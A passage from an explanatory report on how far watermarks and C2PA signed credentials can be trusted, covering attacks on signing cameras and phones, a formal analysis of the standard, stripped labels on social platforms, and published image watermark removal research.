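1. The definition. "Provably undetectable" means that the mark doesn't noticeably change the model's output. A buyer who wants to catch edited essays needs a theorem about robustness, and one who fears false attribution needs a theorem about forgery. If the vendor offers both, the buyer should ask whether the same detector provides them.

2. The assumption. The vendor should name the hard problem and give the cost of the best known attack at the settings in the product, since a proof about ever longer codes can hold for a mark that somebody can detect in a second.

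3. The permitted edits. "Robust to 40 per cent errors" may refer to random errors in the code, which a customer will never see. The buyer should ask whether the theorem covers cropping, paraphrase and translation, and whether the attacker in the proof can use the detector.

4. The product. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, present a practical scheme, which they tested on two language models, and a separate theoretical one with a proof of undetectability. They keep the two apart, but an advertisement could easily combine the test results of one with the proof of the other. Shorter codes, a different way of generating keys or a faster detector can also take a product outside its theorem, much as the KRACK attack exploited a step that the Wi-Fi proof had left out. A vendor who has made such changes should be able to explain why the proof still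 applies. Otherwise the buyer should judge the product by its measured detection and false positive rates, like any other watermark.

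## Signed cameras and the C2PA standard under outside test, 2025 and 2026

Every attack that defeated a signing camera in 2025 or 2026 left the signature algorithm unbroken. Some attackers got a genuine camera or phone to sign a picture it had not taken, and others exploited gaps in how validators check the result. The simplest attack is older than C2PA and works on a camera with no faults.

### Photographing a screen

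A camera that signs its footage will sign a deepfake filmed from a screen just as it would a real event. Boneh, Grotto and colleagues described this analog hole in *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019), two years before C2PA was founded. They called it a "fairly obvious" idea to give every camera a tamper-proof signing key, which deepfake software would not have. But besides the analog hole, they expected problems with issuing so many keys and with ordinary edits such as cropping.

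They thought traces left by the screen would rarely reveal the trick unless the signature also covered other evidence, such as where the video was recorded. If a video appears to show a speech in Washington, a signed location in another city would be hard to explain.

C2PA's *Security Considerations* mentions optical illusions designed for cameras as well as a photographed television. YouTube, which shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos with C2PA data, calls the problem "air-gapping". According to YouTube's help page, a recording of a screen that shows synthetic content isn't eligible for the notice. But the notice relies on data from the camera, so YouTube can enforce this rule only if the camera detects the screen, and YouTube leaves that to the manufacturers.

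Sony says its 3D verification can tell a three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026 the service covers only still pictures, so it does not address the filmed deepfake that Boneh and colleagues described. Sony gives no error rates, and a buyer would need to know how often the check accepts a picture on a screen and how often it rejects a genuine scene. Press photographers often have good reason to photograph flat things, such as documents and posters. Even a perfect check would show only that the scene had depth, and somebody could still have staged it.

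Apple announced its own signing mode, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that the phone signs the data at the sensor, and Apple's cloud servers then develop the picture under an Apple signature. Developers discussing the design online objected that someone could photograph a screen, and that users' anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Gregory welcomed the feature but also raised questions. He quotes Apple's promise that people can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Taken literally, that promise holds even for a photographed screen, because the screen is what the sensor saw. Apple also promises that users can "prove the authenticity" of an image, which is a much broader claim that a photographed deepfake would contradict.

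### Data that never passed through the lens

A more skilled attacker can open a camera and feed it a fake picture from the inside, a threat that C2PA also lists. Jang (2025) explains in *Signing Right Away* that in most phones and cameras, the sensor sends its data to the processor without encryption or any proof of origin. The processor therefore cannot distinguish the sensor's data from a synthetic video inserted on the way, and a signing program will sign either.

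Jang proposes that the sensor and the processor first prove their identities to each other. The sensor would then encrypt every frame and add a code that exposes any change, along with a counter so that nobody can reuse an old frame. A part of the processor that the phone's operating system cannot reach would develop and sign the picture.

This design has some prototyping behind it and is a sensible defense against injection. It protects the link from the sensor to the signed file, which is less than the "unbreakable link to reality at the moment of capture" that Jang promises. If somebody points the camera at a television, the sensor still proves its identity, the codes match, the counter advances and the file gets its signature.

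### Nikon's Z6 III

After ElcomSoft extracted the signing key from Nikon's older cameras in 2011, Nikon built a new system on the C2PA standard. It released a beta version on 27 August 2025 in an update for the Z6 III, a mirrorless camera.

Early in September, the photographer Adam Horshack reported that the Nikon Z6 III would sign a picture it had not taken. He had two of the cameras and had set up only one for signing. With the other, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". The signing camera's function for combining several exposures into one picture accepted this photograph without checking where it came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the result passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online verification tool as a genuine Z6 III photograph.

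Later that month Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explained that the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, so the camera had not photographed a screen. A check for three-dimensional subjects at the lens would have had nothing to examine.

Horshack stressed that he had not broken the camera's cryptography. By cryptographers' definition he forged nothing, because the rightful signer made every signature. C2PA's threat document covers the case under misuse of a legitimate signing tool. Horshack suggested that Nikon stop signing pictures made with this function, and PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse unsigned pictures as ingredients. Manufacturers face the harder task of finding every function through which a picture can enter the camera,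 including those designed years before anyone planned to sign the results.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, eight days after the launch, and suspended the service. It then emailed registered users to apologise and say it would invalidate the certificates it had issued. Photographers who had used the function honestly could no longer offer its credentials as proof of where their pictures came from.

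Even after the suspension, a Z6 III that already had a certificate could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. The bigger obstacle was that the available validation tools did not check by default whether an authority had revoked a certificate, although C2PA's software could do so. When Horshack switched the check on, his images failed validation. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check standard, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could". In *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, heise expected that a final repair would also require new camera software.

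### What the conformance programme checks

C2PA opened its conformance programme in June 2025, about ten weeks before Nikon's launch, so that buyers could find products that follow the standard. It covers validators, certificate authorities and products that create manifests. A maker signs a legal agreement and submits evidence, and C2PA puts successful products on a public list.

Products that create manifests also receive a security level. C2PA used the threats in its security document to write requirements for protecting the content before signing, the device or software that signs it, and the signing key. When a device applies for a certificate, the certificate authority checks the product's design and the state of that device, then records the level in the certificate. The highest level so far is Assurance Level 2.

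In its September 2025 white paper, C2PA said this gives the public confidence and "guarantees interoperability" between products. C2PA had not requested any independent review of the standard, but it mentioned several by organisations and individuals, most of them sent to it directly. The two public reviews it named were NIST's 2024 report and a guide by the US National Security Agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. NIST's report is a useful overview of many techniques, not an attempt to break one of them.

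In an analysis that appeared in April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues criticised version 0.1 of C2PA's product certification programme. They found that C2PA relies largely on what makers report about their own products, does not examine how a product works or its source code, and sets no security requirements for validators. In the abstract of the full paper, they go further and say that the programme certifies products without "defined requirements". That is too sweeping for cameras and editing programs, for which C2PA does publish requirements.

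Canon's 2007 certificate had the opposite weakness, because independent evaluators tested the system only against unskilled attackers. A buyer would want independent tests like Canon's against the stronger attacker that C2PA describes.

### A phone that signs anything

Google's Pixel 10 phones were an early success for the programme. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced for Google that the Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, and that Android was the only mobile platform whose apps could currently do so. The website Android Authority had already tried to fake the phone's credentials with simple methods, such as swapping manifests between a real picture and an AI-edited one. All its attempts failed, as they should, because the hard binding exposes a swapped manifest.

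In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that validated as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He chose this app because it had the highest rating (Buchanan 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*).

Google's servers issue the app a certificate only after checking that it is running on an untampered phone. The check uses reports from the phone's hardware, including whether start-up protection is on and how recent the security update is. If an attacker takes control of the phone through a software flaw, these reports do not change, because the protection is still on and the update is still recent. The attacker cannot copy the signing key, which is held in a secure chip, but can use the chip to sign any data in the app's name, including synthetic images, which the chip cannot distinguish from photographs.

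Buchanan's attacker needs complete control of one phone. At the time of the demonstration, an attacker could gain this even on a fully updated Pixel because Google had not yet fixed a software flaw. Buchanan also physically tampered with the hardware, which software updates generally cannot prevent. Governments and forensics companies have their own undisclosed methods, and Buchanan thinks they, least of all, should be able to forge a signed photograph.

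Buchanan concludes from this that C2PA on Android is broken "in a way that cannot be realistically patched". The demonstration proves that it is broken. The claim that it cannot be patched is a judgement about phones already on sale, and Buchanan's own tests give some reason for caution, since a security update stopped the hardware method on a Samsung phone. Either way, someone looking at a picture today cannot use the validator's badge to tell a forged photograph from a genuine one, because it would be the same for both.

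Buchanan had told the companies concerned at least 90 days earlier. A demonstration video on YouTube also carried the "captured with a camera" notice, although no camera had recorded it. The notice disappeared on the day Buchanan published. Buchanan assumed that Google, which owns YouTube, had removed it by hand, and posted another video. Removing the notice from one known fake does not remove it from fakes that nobody has reported.

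C2PA itself recommends the defence that failed. Its security document advises makers to prevent misuse of signing tools by using the phone platform's own anti-abuse features, such as Google's Play Integrity service. Buchanan found that taking control of the phone defeats that service too. Jang's design might have blocked this attack, but only if the isolated part of the processor refused to sign anything that had not come directly from the sensor.

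The label is still useful against casual dishonesty, since Android Authority's failed attempts are probably typical of what most people would try. But a newspaper that receives a signed photograph of a massacre has to consider who might want to fake it, and some of those people can afford to buy a phone and hire an expert.

### The analysis led from Maryland

The most thorough outside examination of the standard came from eleven researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Co-authors included Edward Zieglar of the National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz, a computer-forensics specialist who had been evaluating C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC (2026). UMBC said the group, its *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, would propose repairs, and hoped that a corrected standard would win over organisations that distrusted it.

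Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of validators and the conformance programme, and carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers write a mathematical model of the protocol in which the signatures are perfect and an attacker can intercept, delete or replace messages between the parties. Software then works out which sequences of events could have led to what one party sees. The analysis found that a validator can receive a photograph with a valid signature and a valid timestamp that the camera never had. Since the model already assumes perfect signatures, a stronger signature algorithm would not fix this flaw.

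They credit C2PA with two security goals and add three that they consider essential for any system of this kind.

| Goal | What it requires | Set by | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the manifest | C2PA | Fails if validators accept compromised certificates |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the bytes that the hash covers | C2PA | Fails for the same reason |
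| Timestamp agreement | The camera and the validator agree on the timestamp | The researchers | Timestamps can be replaced undetected |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same version and trust list agree | The researchers | Validators contradicted one another |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect any change to the file | The researchers | A changed location went undetected |

They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five. Accepting compromised certificates is enough to defeat all five, because anyone with a working key can change a manifest or a picture and sign it again.

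### Revocation

A validator can check whether a certificate has been revoked by querying the issuing authority about it or by downloading a list of every certificate the authority has revoked. The query reveals to the authority that somebody is examining a file from a particular signer, which could be dangerous if the signer is a dissident. Downloading the list does not reveal which certificate the validator is checking.

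C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional out of concern for privacy. It allowed only queries about individual certificates and forbade revocation lists. Golaszewski and colleagues think both decisions are wrong, because a system that uses certificates has to check for revoked ones, and because lists would protect privacy better than individual queries.

C2PA instead prefers that the signer fetch the certificate authority's confirmation that its certificate is in good standing and store it in the manifest, so the viewer's software doesn't need to contact anyone. This works well when a thief steals a key on a known date, since pictures signed before the theft should stay valid. It would not have helped with the Z6 III, because the camera's certificate was in good standing when Horshack used it. Nikon revoked the certificate only after the fault became known, so only a later check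 could catch the forgeries.

Golaszewski and colleagues describe how validators handled an AI image that Horshack's camera signed. They report that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but that "over six months later" Adobe's validator still showed the signature as valid. Another validator showed it as invalid, but neither showed the user that the certificate had been revoked.

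Those dates do not quite match. The analysis is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after 1 November. PetaPixel reported in September 2025 that Horshack's images already failed with the check switched on, and that date would fit "over six months" much better. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* describes the revocation both as something Nikon "will" do and as already in force. Nikon may have announced it in September and finished it in November, or one of the dates may be wrong. Whichever is true, a major validator accepted a known forgery for at least several months.

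### Timestamps and expiry

C2PA's signature protects the picture and its record, and a trusted timestamp protects the signature. The signature does not cover the timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to an image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. Some conforming validators also accepted timestamps that conflicted with each other.

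An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so replacing a timestamp in this way can make an old recording look newer but cannot make a new one look old. C2PA had already described this attack in its security document. The researchers proved that the protocol permits it and found evidence that validators fail to warn users. They suggest that the signer put a timestamp inside the signed record, which is close to one of the remedies C2PA had offered as optional advice.

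They also found signed files that had become unverifiable, sometimes within months. One, an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State, validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature like this one could lapse about halfway through that period.

C2PA's *Security Considerations* states that manifests "can be validated indefinitely", even if their credentials later expire or are revoked. According to the white paper, this requires a trusted timestamp added before the certificate expires. Timestamps are optional, so the statement is true of only some manifests. An archive that wants to keep signed pictures for decades has to make sure each one is timestamped before its certificate expires.

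Signature expiry may help protect privacy. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compared the UMBC paper with work by Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS, who fears that long provenance records could help governments profile journalists and activists. McCollum observes that if signatures stop validating within a year, an automated profile cannot reliably reach back much further. However, expiry also hurts journalists who need the same signatures as evidence.

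### Bytes outside the signature

Signers may leave some metadata out of the hard binding, partly so that people can later delete private details such as their location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the photograph's GPS location in this unprotected part. When Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of its pictures, a conforming validator reported no problem and displayed the false location.

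Most viewers would assume that a location shown beside a successful check had passed the check. An unprotected location also seriously weakens defenses against the analog hole, because Boneh and colleagues thought evidence such as a signed location might expose a recording of a screen. The researchers suggest protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to handle deletions, so that a photographer could still remove a location but nobody could replace it undetected.

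### Validators that disagree

Disagreements like the one over Horshack's image also occurred with other files. The researchers found that widely used validators could give opposite verdicts on the same file and disagree about whether AI had produced it. The researchers attribute this to manifests that omit information such as the version of the standard, rules that leave validators too much freedom, and certification that doesn't include a review of the source code.

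Disagreement between validators is awkward for C2PA, which presents the conformance programme as a guarantee that products work together. Dishonest people can also exploit it by sending their audience to whichever validator gives the answer they want. An editor who is unsure about a picture can compare several validators, but needs some other way to decide which is right.

### Goals that C2PA never promised

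C2PA published its white paper seven months before the UMBC analysis, so it was responding to earlier critics, though several of their complaints were similar to UMBC's. C2PA defended its certificates as long-established technology. It said that it writes the standard but does not build the products, and that a tool that implements the standard incorrectly will not work as intended. It also said that offline signers can add evidence of a certificate's status later.

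Like C2PA, Golaszewski and colleagues call the underlying cryptography "battle tested", but they say the way the standard combines its parts has failed their tests. The reply that faulty products are to blame is reasonable for Nikon's camera, where the standard did not require the mistake. It does not explain the findings on revocation and timestamps, because a product can follow the standard exactly and still accept a revoked certificate or show a replaced date.

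A stronger objection is that the researchers judge C2PA against five security claims, though they themselves say that the standard makes only two. C2PA deliberately leaves some bytes unprotected for privacy, and its documents describe both the excluded bytes and the replacement of timestamps. A critic who says that C2PA "fails" at strong file integrity is therefore disagreeing with a design decision.

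The objection is fair for strong file integrity and, to a lesser degree, for timestamps. It is weaker for consistency between validators, since C2PA advertises interoperability. It does not answer the revocation finding, because the revocation problem defeats the two goals C2PA did set. C2PA can reply that its threat model assumes attackers start without a key, and that it acknowledges in its documents that a stolen key works until users learn it has been revoked. But the standard does not require validators to check for revocation, so some users may never learn of it.

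A court that wants to know when somebody took a photograph needs a reliable timestamp, whether or not anyone promised one, so Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for such purposes yet, though they call it a promising idea. They also say that promotional material, including a video by Adobe, has overstated what the system does.

Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, though their summary does not list which ones. The researchers still want C2PA to require revocation checks, tie timestamps securely to the content, protect whole files, ensure that validators agree, and have independent auditors examine certified products. According to the researchers, version 2.4, which C2PA released in April 2026, addressed none of these concerns.

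## Lost labels, removed image watermarks and layered schemes, 2023 to 2026

Many pictures and videos lose their manifests before anyone checks them. How a viewer should interpret a missing mark depends on how often marks are lost unintentionally.

### How a manifest disappears

As an example of deliberate stripping, C2PA describes someone who downloads a picture from a social media site, removes its manifest and posts the picture again.

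Platforms also remove manifests by accident. They commonly shrink and compress uploads, which creates a new file, and the manifest is lost unless the software copies it across. Even a copied manifest fails the check, because its hard binding no longer matches the new bytes. The platform would also have to sign a second manifest recording the compression, as an editing program does after a crop. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of how different kinds of marks fail, suggests that platforms explore doing this.

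Some files lose their manifests before anyone uploads them. OpenAI's video generator Sora attached a manifest to its videos. The Decoder found that the site's download button kept the manifest, but saving a video through the browser produced a copy without it.

### Tests on social platforms

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* tested how eight major platforms handled a video made with Sora. Before the upload, the video's manifest named OpenAI and contained the words "Created using Generative AI". All eight platforms removed the manifest when the video was posted with the default settings. Only YouTube showed a notice, which viewers had to click to find in the video's description. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

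A test with one video can't measure how often a platform fails, but the loss of the manifest in all eight cases suggests that removal was routine. The Washington Post called the manifest "tamperproof", as many people do, although platforms had removed it just by processing an upload.

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. The companies that replied did not dispute the findings.

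In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table gives the results and shows what a viewer could infer from a missing label if half of all posts were AI-generated and platforms never labelled a genuine one.

| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated |
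|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 25% |
| YouTube | about 50% | about 33% |
| TikTok | about 33% | about 40% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 46% |

In this example, a viewer would put the chance that a post is AI-generated at 50 per cent before looking for a label. Finding no label on Instagram lowers that chance by only four points. Even on LinkedIn, one unlabelled post in four would be AI-generated. These figures overstate how informative a missing label is, because the test used generators whose makers try to mark their output. People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark.

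### Why the labels went missing

Few of these failures involved an attack. The IPTC, the news industry body that maintains a widely used photo metadata format, explained the March results by which signals each company writes and reads.

OpenAI and Google recorded the AI origin in a C2PA manifest, but used different versions of the standard. Meta's generator recorded it in an ordinary metadata field defined by the IPTC. LinkedIn seemed to read only C2PA manifests, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta, which fits its score of two thirds. Instagram seemed to read only the IPTC field. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests.

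The IPTC recommends that every generator write both signals. This would take little effort and help with honest content, but it would not stop anyone from deliberately stripping them. Anybody can also edit the ordinary field, because it has no signature.

Platforms have since turned to other ways of labelling. X is testing an automated system to detect posts that may be AI-generated, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). In December, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Instagram had put more of the responsibility for labelling on the people who post.

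### Finding a stored manifest again

C2PA's answer to stripping is the soft binding. C2PA describes a lookup service that works roughly as follows:

1. The program that creates a picture hides a watermark with an identification number in it, or calculates a fingerprint from how it looks. It also stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
2. Somebody, or some platform, removes the manifest from the file.
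3. A validator finds no manifest, so it reads the watermark or calculates the fingerprint and asks the repository for a match.
4. The repository returns the stored manifest.

An attacker can damage a watermark but can't remove a fingerprint, because a fingerprint adds nothing to the picture. But a fingerprint has to stay the same when a picture is compressed, so it must ignore small differences, and two different pictures can end up with the same fingerprint. For example, a very simple fingerprint might divide a picture into 64 squares and record whether each is brighter or darker than average. Two photographs of the same podium with different speakers could easily produce the same 64 values.

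A collision occurs when two different pictures match the same record. C2PA warns that attackers could exploit collisions in two ways. An attacker might make a false picture that matches a genuine one, so that the validator shows the genuine picture's history beside the false one. Or the attacker might store a false manifest that matches somebody else's genuine picture, so that anyone who looks up the real picture finds a false history. Both attacks require the ability to create a collision and add records to the repository. C2PA's document leaves the defences to separate guidance and does not estimate how hard collisions are to create.

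Manifest repositories also raise privacy problems. A photographer might remove a manifest because it shows where or when a picture was taken, but a watermark could still lead strangers to the stored copy. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, which accompanies version 2.4 of the standard, recommends that soft bindings be "opt-in". That is a reasonable protection for photographers, but many files will therefore lack C2PA's main defence against stripping.

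### Removing marks from pictures

An image watermark is embedded in the pixels, so it survives uploads that discard manifests, but it may not survive a deliberate attack. In 2023 several AI companies pledged to develop watermarking, and Google DeepMind released a test version of SynthID for images. Soon afterwards Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland published a study of attacks on watermarks. *Wired* covered it under the headline "Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them", which TRAILS reproduced. "All" referred only to the watermarks the group had tested.

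According to the Lifeboat Foundation's copy of *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, Feizi and his colleagues removed watermarks from AI-generated images and added watermarks to images made by people, which detectors then reported as AI-generated. The forged watermarks matter more to anyone who treats a detected watermark as proof that an image is AI-generated.

The following year, the organisers of a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference invited people to remove invisible watermarks from images. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry as evidence that removal can be nearly complete with very little damage to the image. Unlike the SDMI contest of 2000, this one led to a public description of the winning method, which designers could learn from.

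Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, an attack that uses only the watermarked image, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. The attacker does not know which watermark the image carries and has no key, detector access or similar watermarking model. Kassis and Hengartner reasoned that a watermark able to survive everyday handling must sit in certain general properties of an image, so one attack could work against many schemes.

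Kassis and Hengartner tested seven published schemes, including Stable Signature, from Meta's researchers, and StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, which researchers had considered especially durable. With the most resistant scheme, the detector still found the mark in 43 per cent of the attacked pictures. With schemes that adjust pixels only slightly, the attack damaged pictures less than earlier attacks had. Kassis and Hengartner also reported removing SynthID from 79 per cent of the pictures they tried, a figure that Google disputed.

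That dispute was hard for outsiders to settle. According to the EBU (2026), the European public broadcasters' association, Google first opened its detector only to journalists and early testers in 2025, then made it widely available through Gemini and its other products from late that year. Attackers can use a public detector too, so Young and colleagues recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before releasing one.

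Kassis and Hengartner concluded that watermarking is not a viable defence against deepfakes. Their results support this for an opponent willing to run a removal program. They provide little evidence about how ordinary editing affects watermarks, which is the relevant question for the larger number of people who repost a picture without trying to hide anything.

### Crops, screens and AI editing

In July 2026 Meta released a preview of a detector for Content Seal, the invisible watermark in every picture from its Muse Image generator. Meta said on its website that the detector could identify the company's pictures even after cropping. Vyas and Davis (2026) tested it on 40 of these pictures for a Reuters analysis, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55 per cent) after the pictures were cropped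 to between a third and a half of their original size.

Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the mark was designed to survive common edits but might be lost in heavy cropping. The reply and the original claim can both be true, since neither states how much cropping the mark can survive. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90 per cent of cases would be a great leap from catching none. Ninety per cent is a fair standard for such a tool, but Meta's detector fell well short of it on these crops.

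Photographing a screen can also defeat a watermark detector. The EBU saw SynthID's detector miss a photograph of a screen that showed a Google-generated image. Rephotographing, which gives a picture a genuine signature in analog-hole attacks on signing cameras, here removes a genuine watermark. Someone who photographed a screen only to share the picture would also remove the watermark.

AI editing programs may also erase watermarks from pictures whose owners only want to remove a blemish or brighten the sky. *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is likely. Many editors add random noise to a picture and then use an AI model to rebuild it. The model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, and they lack the watermark's faint pattern, so the pattern tends to disappear. Stronger edits leave less information about the watermark, and beyond a certain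 strength no detector could recover it.

The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. Qi and colleagues call the figures in their results tables "hypothetical but realistic", so quoting them as removal rates would be misleading. Young and colleagues cite a 2025 paper for the same conclusion, but two of its five authors also worked on this one. A buyer who expects customers to use AI editors should ask the vendor for detection rates after edits made with those tools.

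### Which combinations Microsoft trusts

Manifests are exact but easily lost, and watermarks are durable but inexact, so using both looks like an obvious improvement. To examine the idea systematically, Young and colleagues assumed that a company creates a picture in its own secure data centre, signs a manifest, adds a watermark and calculates a fingerprint, and that databases link all of them. They then listed what a validator might find after various attacks and errors. For instance, a manifest can be matching, mismatched or missing.

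They identified 60 combinations and rated 20 as high-confidence. "High confidence" means the file is the one the company signed and nobody has changed the manifest. The table sorts the combinations by the state of the file's manifest.

| Manifest in the file | Combinations | High confidence | Low or lowest confidence | No conclusion possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
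| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 | 14 | 6 |

Sixteen of the 20 combinations that reach high confidence depend on a valid manifest, regardless of the other marks. The other four depend on a watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. None relies on a fingerprint alone, and Young and colleagues would leave fingerprint matches to human investigators.

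The hash condition greatly limits when the watermark can recover a lost manifest. Recovery works if someone removed the manifest and changed nothing else in the file. But if a platform also compressed the picture, its bytes have changed and the hash cannot match. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but Young and colleagues rate that result as low-confidence and advise against showing it to the public, who might trust it too much. Under this rule, a compressed copy on a social media site would usually get no public result.

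The study is also limited because it analyses the 20 combinations on paper rather than testing them in experiments, and some are far more likely than others. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in the standard's success, but its researchers are frank about the weaknesses and expect government attackers to be able to defeat all three methods. They also say that high confidence isn't feasible for pictures from a conventional offline camera, because the device's owner may control the software that signs them.

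### Attacks that reverse the signals

Young and colleagues give examples of several kinds of "reversal" attack, their term for attacks that leave viewers believing the opposite of the truth.

In one attack, the attacker wants people to dismiss a real photograph. They use an AI tool to make a trivial change to it, and the tool truthfully signs the result as AI-modified and adds a watermark. A validator that reads only the watermark reports the image as AI, and viewers may conclude that the event never happened, even though no mark is false. Young and colleagues suggest showing a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed, so that viewers can see how little the AI did.

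In another, the attacker removes the marks from an AI-generated picture and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. A validator can catch this only if someone has discovered the theft and the validator's trust list is up to date. Otherwise, as Young and colleagues acknowledge, even a validator that follows their high-confidence rule may display the false history. The attacks on the Nikon Z6 III and the Pixel phone produced a similar result without a stolen certificate, because the attackers got the device itself to sign.

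An attacker can also change the date in a photograph's ordinary, unsigned metadata to make an old disaster look current. A platform can prevent this by ignoring unsigned metadata, but one that shows whatever metadata it finds in order to label more pictures would be vulnerable.

### A valid manifest and a contradicting watermark

Young and colleagues write that once a manifest is valid and its hash matches, there is "no need to check watermark or fingerprint". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, from researchers at Case Western Reserve University and the University of California, Los Angeles, examines how that rule can fail. It tests whether one picture can carry both a valid manifest describing human editing and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated.

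They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, with its built-in watermark turned off. They then added Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta's research group that hides 256 bits in the pixels. Their detector reported a watermark if it recovered at least 192 of the bits (three quarters) correctly. In an unmarked image, about half the bits match by chance. If the bits behave like coin tosses, fewer than one unmarked image in a million billion would reach the threshold.

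They prepared seven versions of each picture, 3,500 in all.

| Version of the 500 pictures | What the manifest declared | Lowest share of bits recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | No manifest | 41.0% |
| Watermark | No manifest | 97.3% |
| Watermark | Created by AI | 97.3% |
| Watermark | Edited by a person | 97.3% |
| Watermark, then JPEG compression | Edited by a person | 97.3% |
| Watermark, then a 10 per cent crop and resizing | Edited by a person | 90.2% |
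| Watermark, then a simulated screenshot | Edited by a person | 90.6% |

All 500 pictures in the fourth row had a manifest that passed the cryptographic check and a watermark that the detector found. Neither check used the other's result, so neither could expose the contradiction between manifest and watermark. The researchers did not break any cryptography. They say a misleading manifest differs from an honest one only in omitting the field that declares AI origin, but their misleading version also named a different action and program. The C2PA standard did not require signers to include that field.

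The researchers signed the manifests with a certificate they had made themselves. In C2PA's terms the manifests were valid but not trusted, and the public Content Credentials Verify tool displayed an unrecognised-issuer warning. It still showed the misleading picture as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. The researchers argue that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning but not the contradiction. That is very likely, because the signature check does not examine the watermark, but they did not demonstrate it or test the systems that platforms use internally.

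Microsoft's table of 60 combinations includes valid manifests alongside watermarks that are missing, unreadable or in agreement, but not alongside a watermark whose stored record fails to match. Young and colleagues say that the table is not exhaustive. Their rule is sensible for a picture that a company both generated and signed in its own data centre, but much less so when the signer is a phone or an editing program that did not create the pixels.

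The proposed repair is to check both marks and flag any picture whose watermark indicates AI origin but whose manifest omits it. This joint check classified all 3,500 pictures correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory marks. The perfect score owes a lot to the test design, because every picture had either an intact Pixel Seal watermark or none, and the crop removed only a tenth of the picture. The Reuters testers, who kept between a third and a half of each picture, got a very different result when they used Meta's Content Seal detector.

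### Whether a second layer helps

Layered schemes help most when a label is lost by accident. If a platform drops a manifest, a surviving watermark can still show where the picture came from. Companies have begun to combine the two. According to the EBU, OpenAI now embeds Google's SynthID in its output alongside C2PA metadata, and Gemini can check for both. In five tests by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, Gemini also recognised Google-generated images after their watermarks had been removed. Five pictures are too few to establish a rate, but the results are consistent with a backup signal having worked.

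A joint check can also expose someone who signs an AI-generated picture as a human's work but leaves the watermark in it. A more careful deceiver would remove the watermark first, and UnMarker shows that this can be done without knowing which watermark it is. The picture would then have a valid manifest and no watermark to contradict it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* calls this failure arguably more dangerous than the contradiction it reports, because the paper's check cannot detect it.

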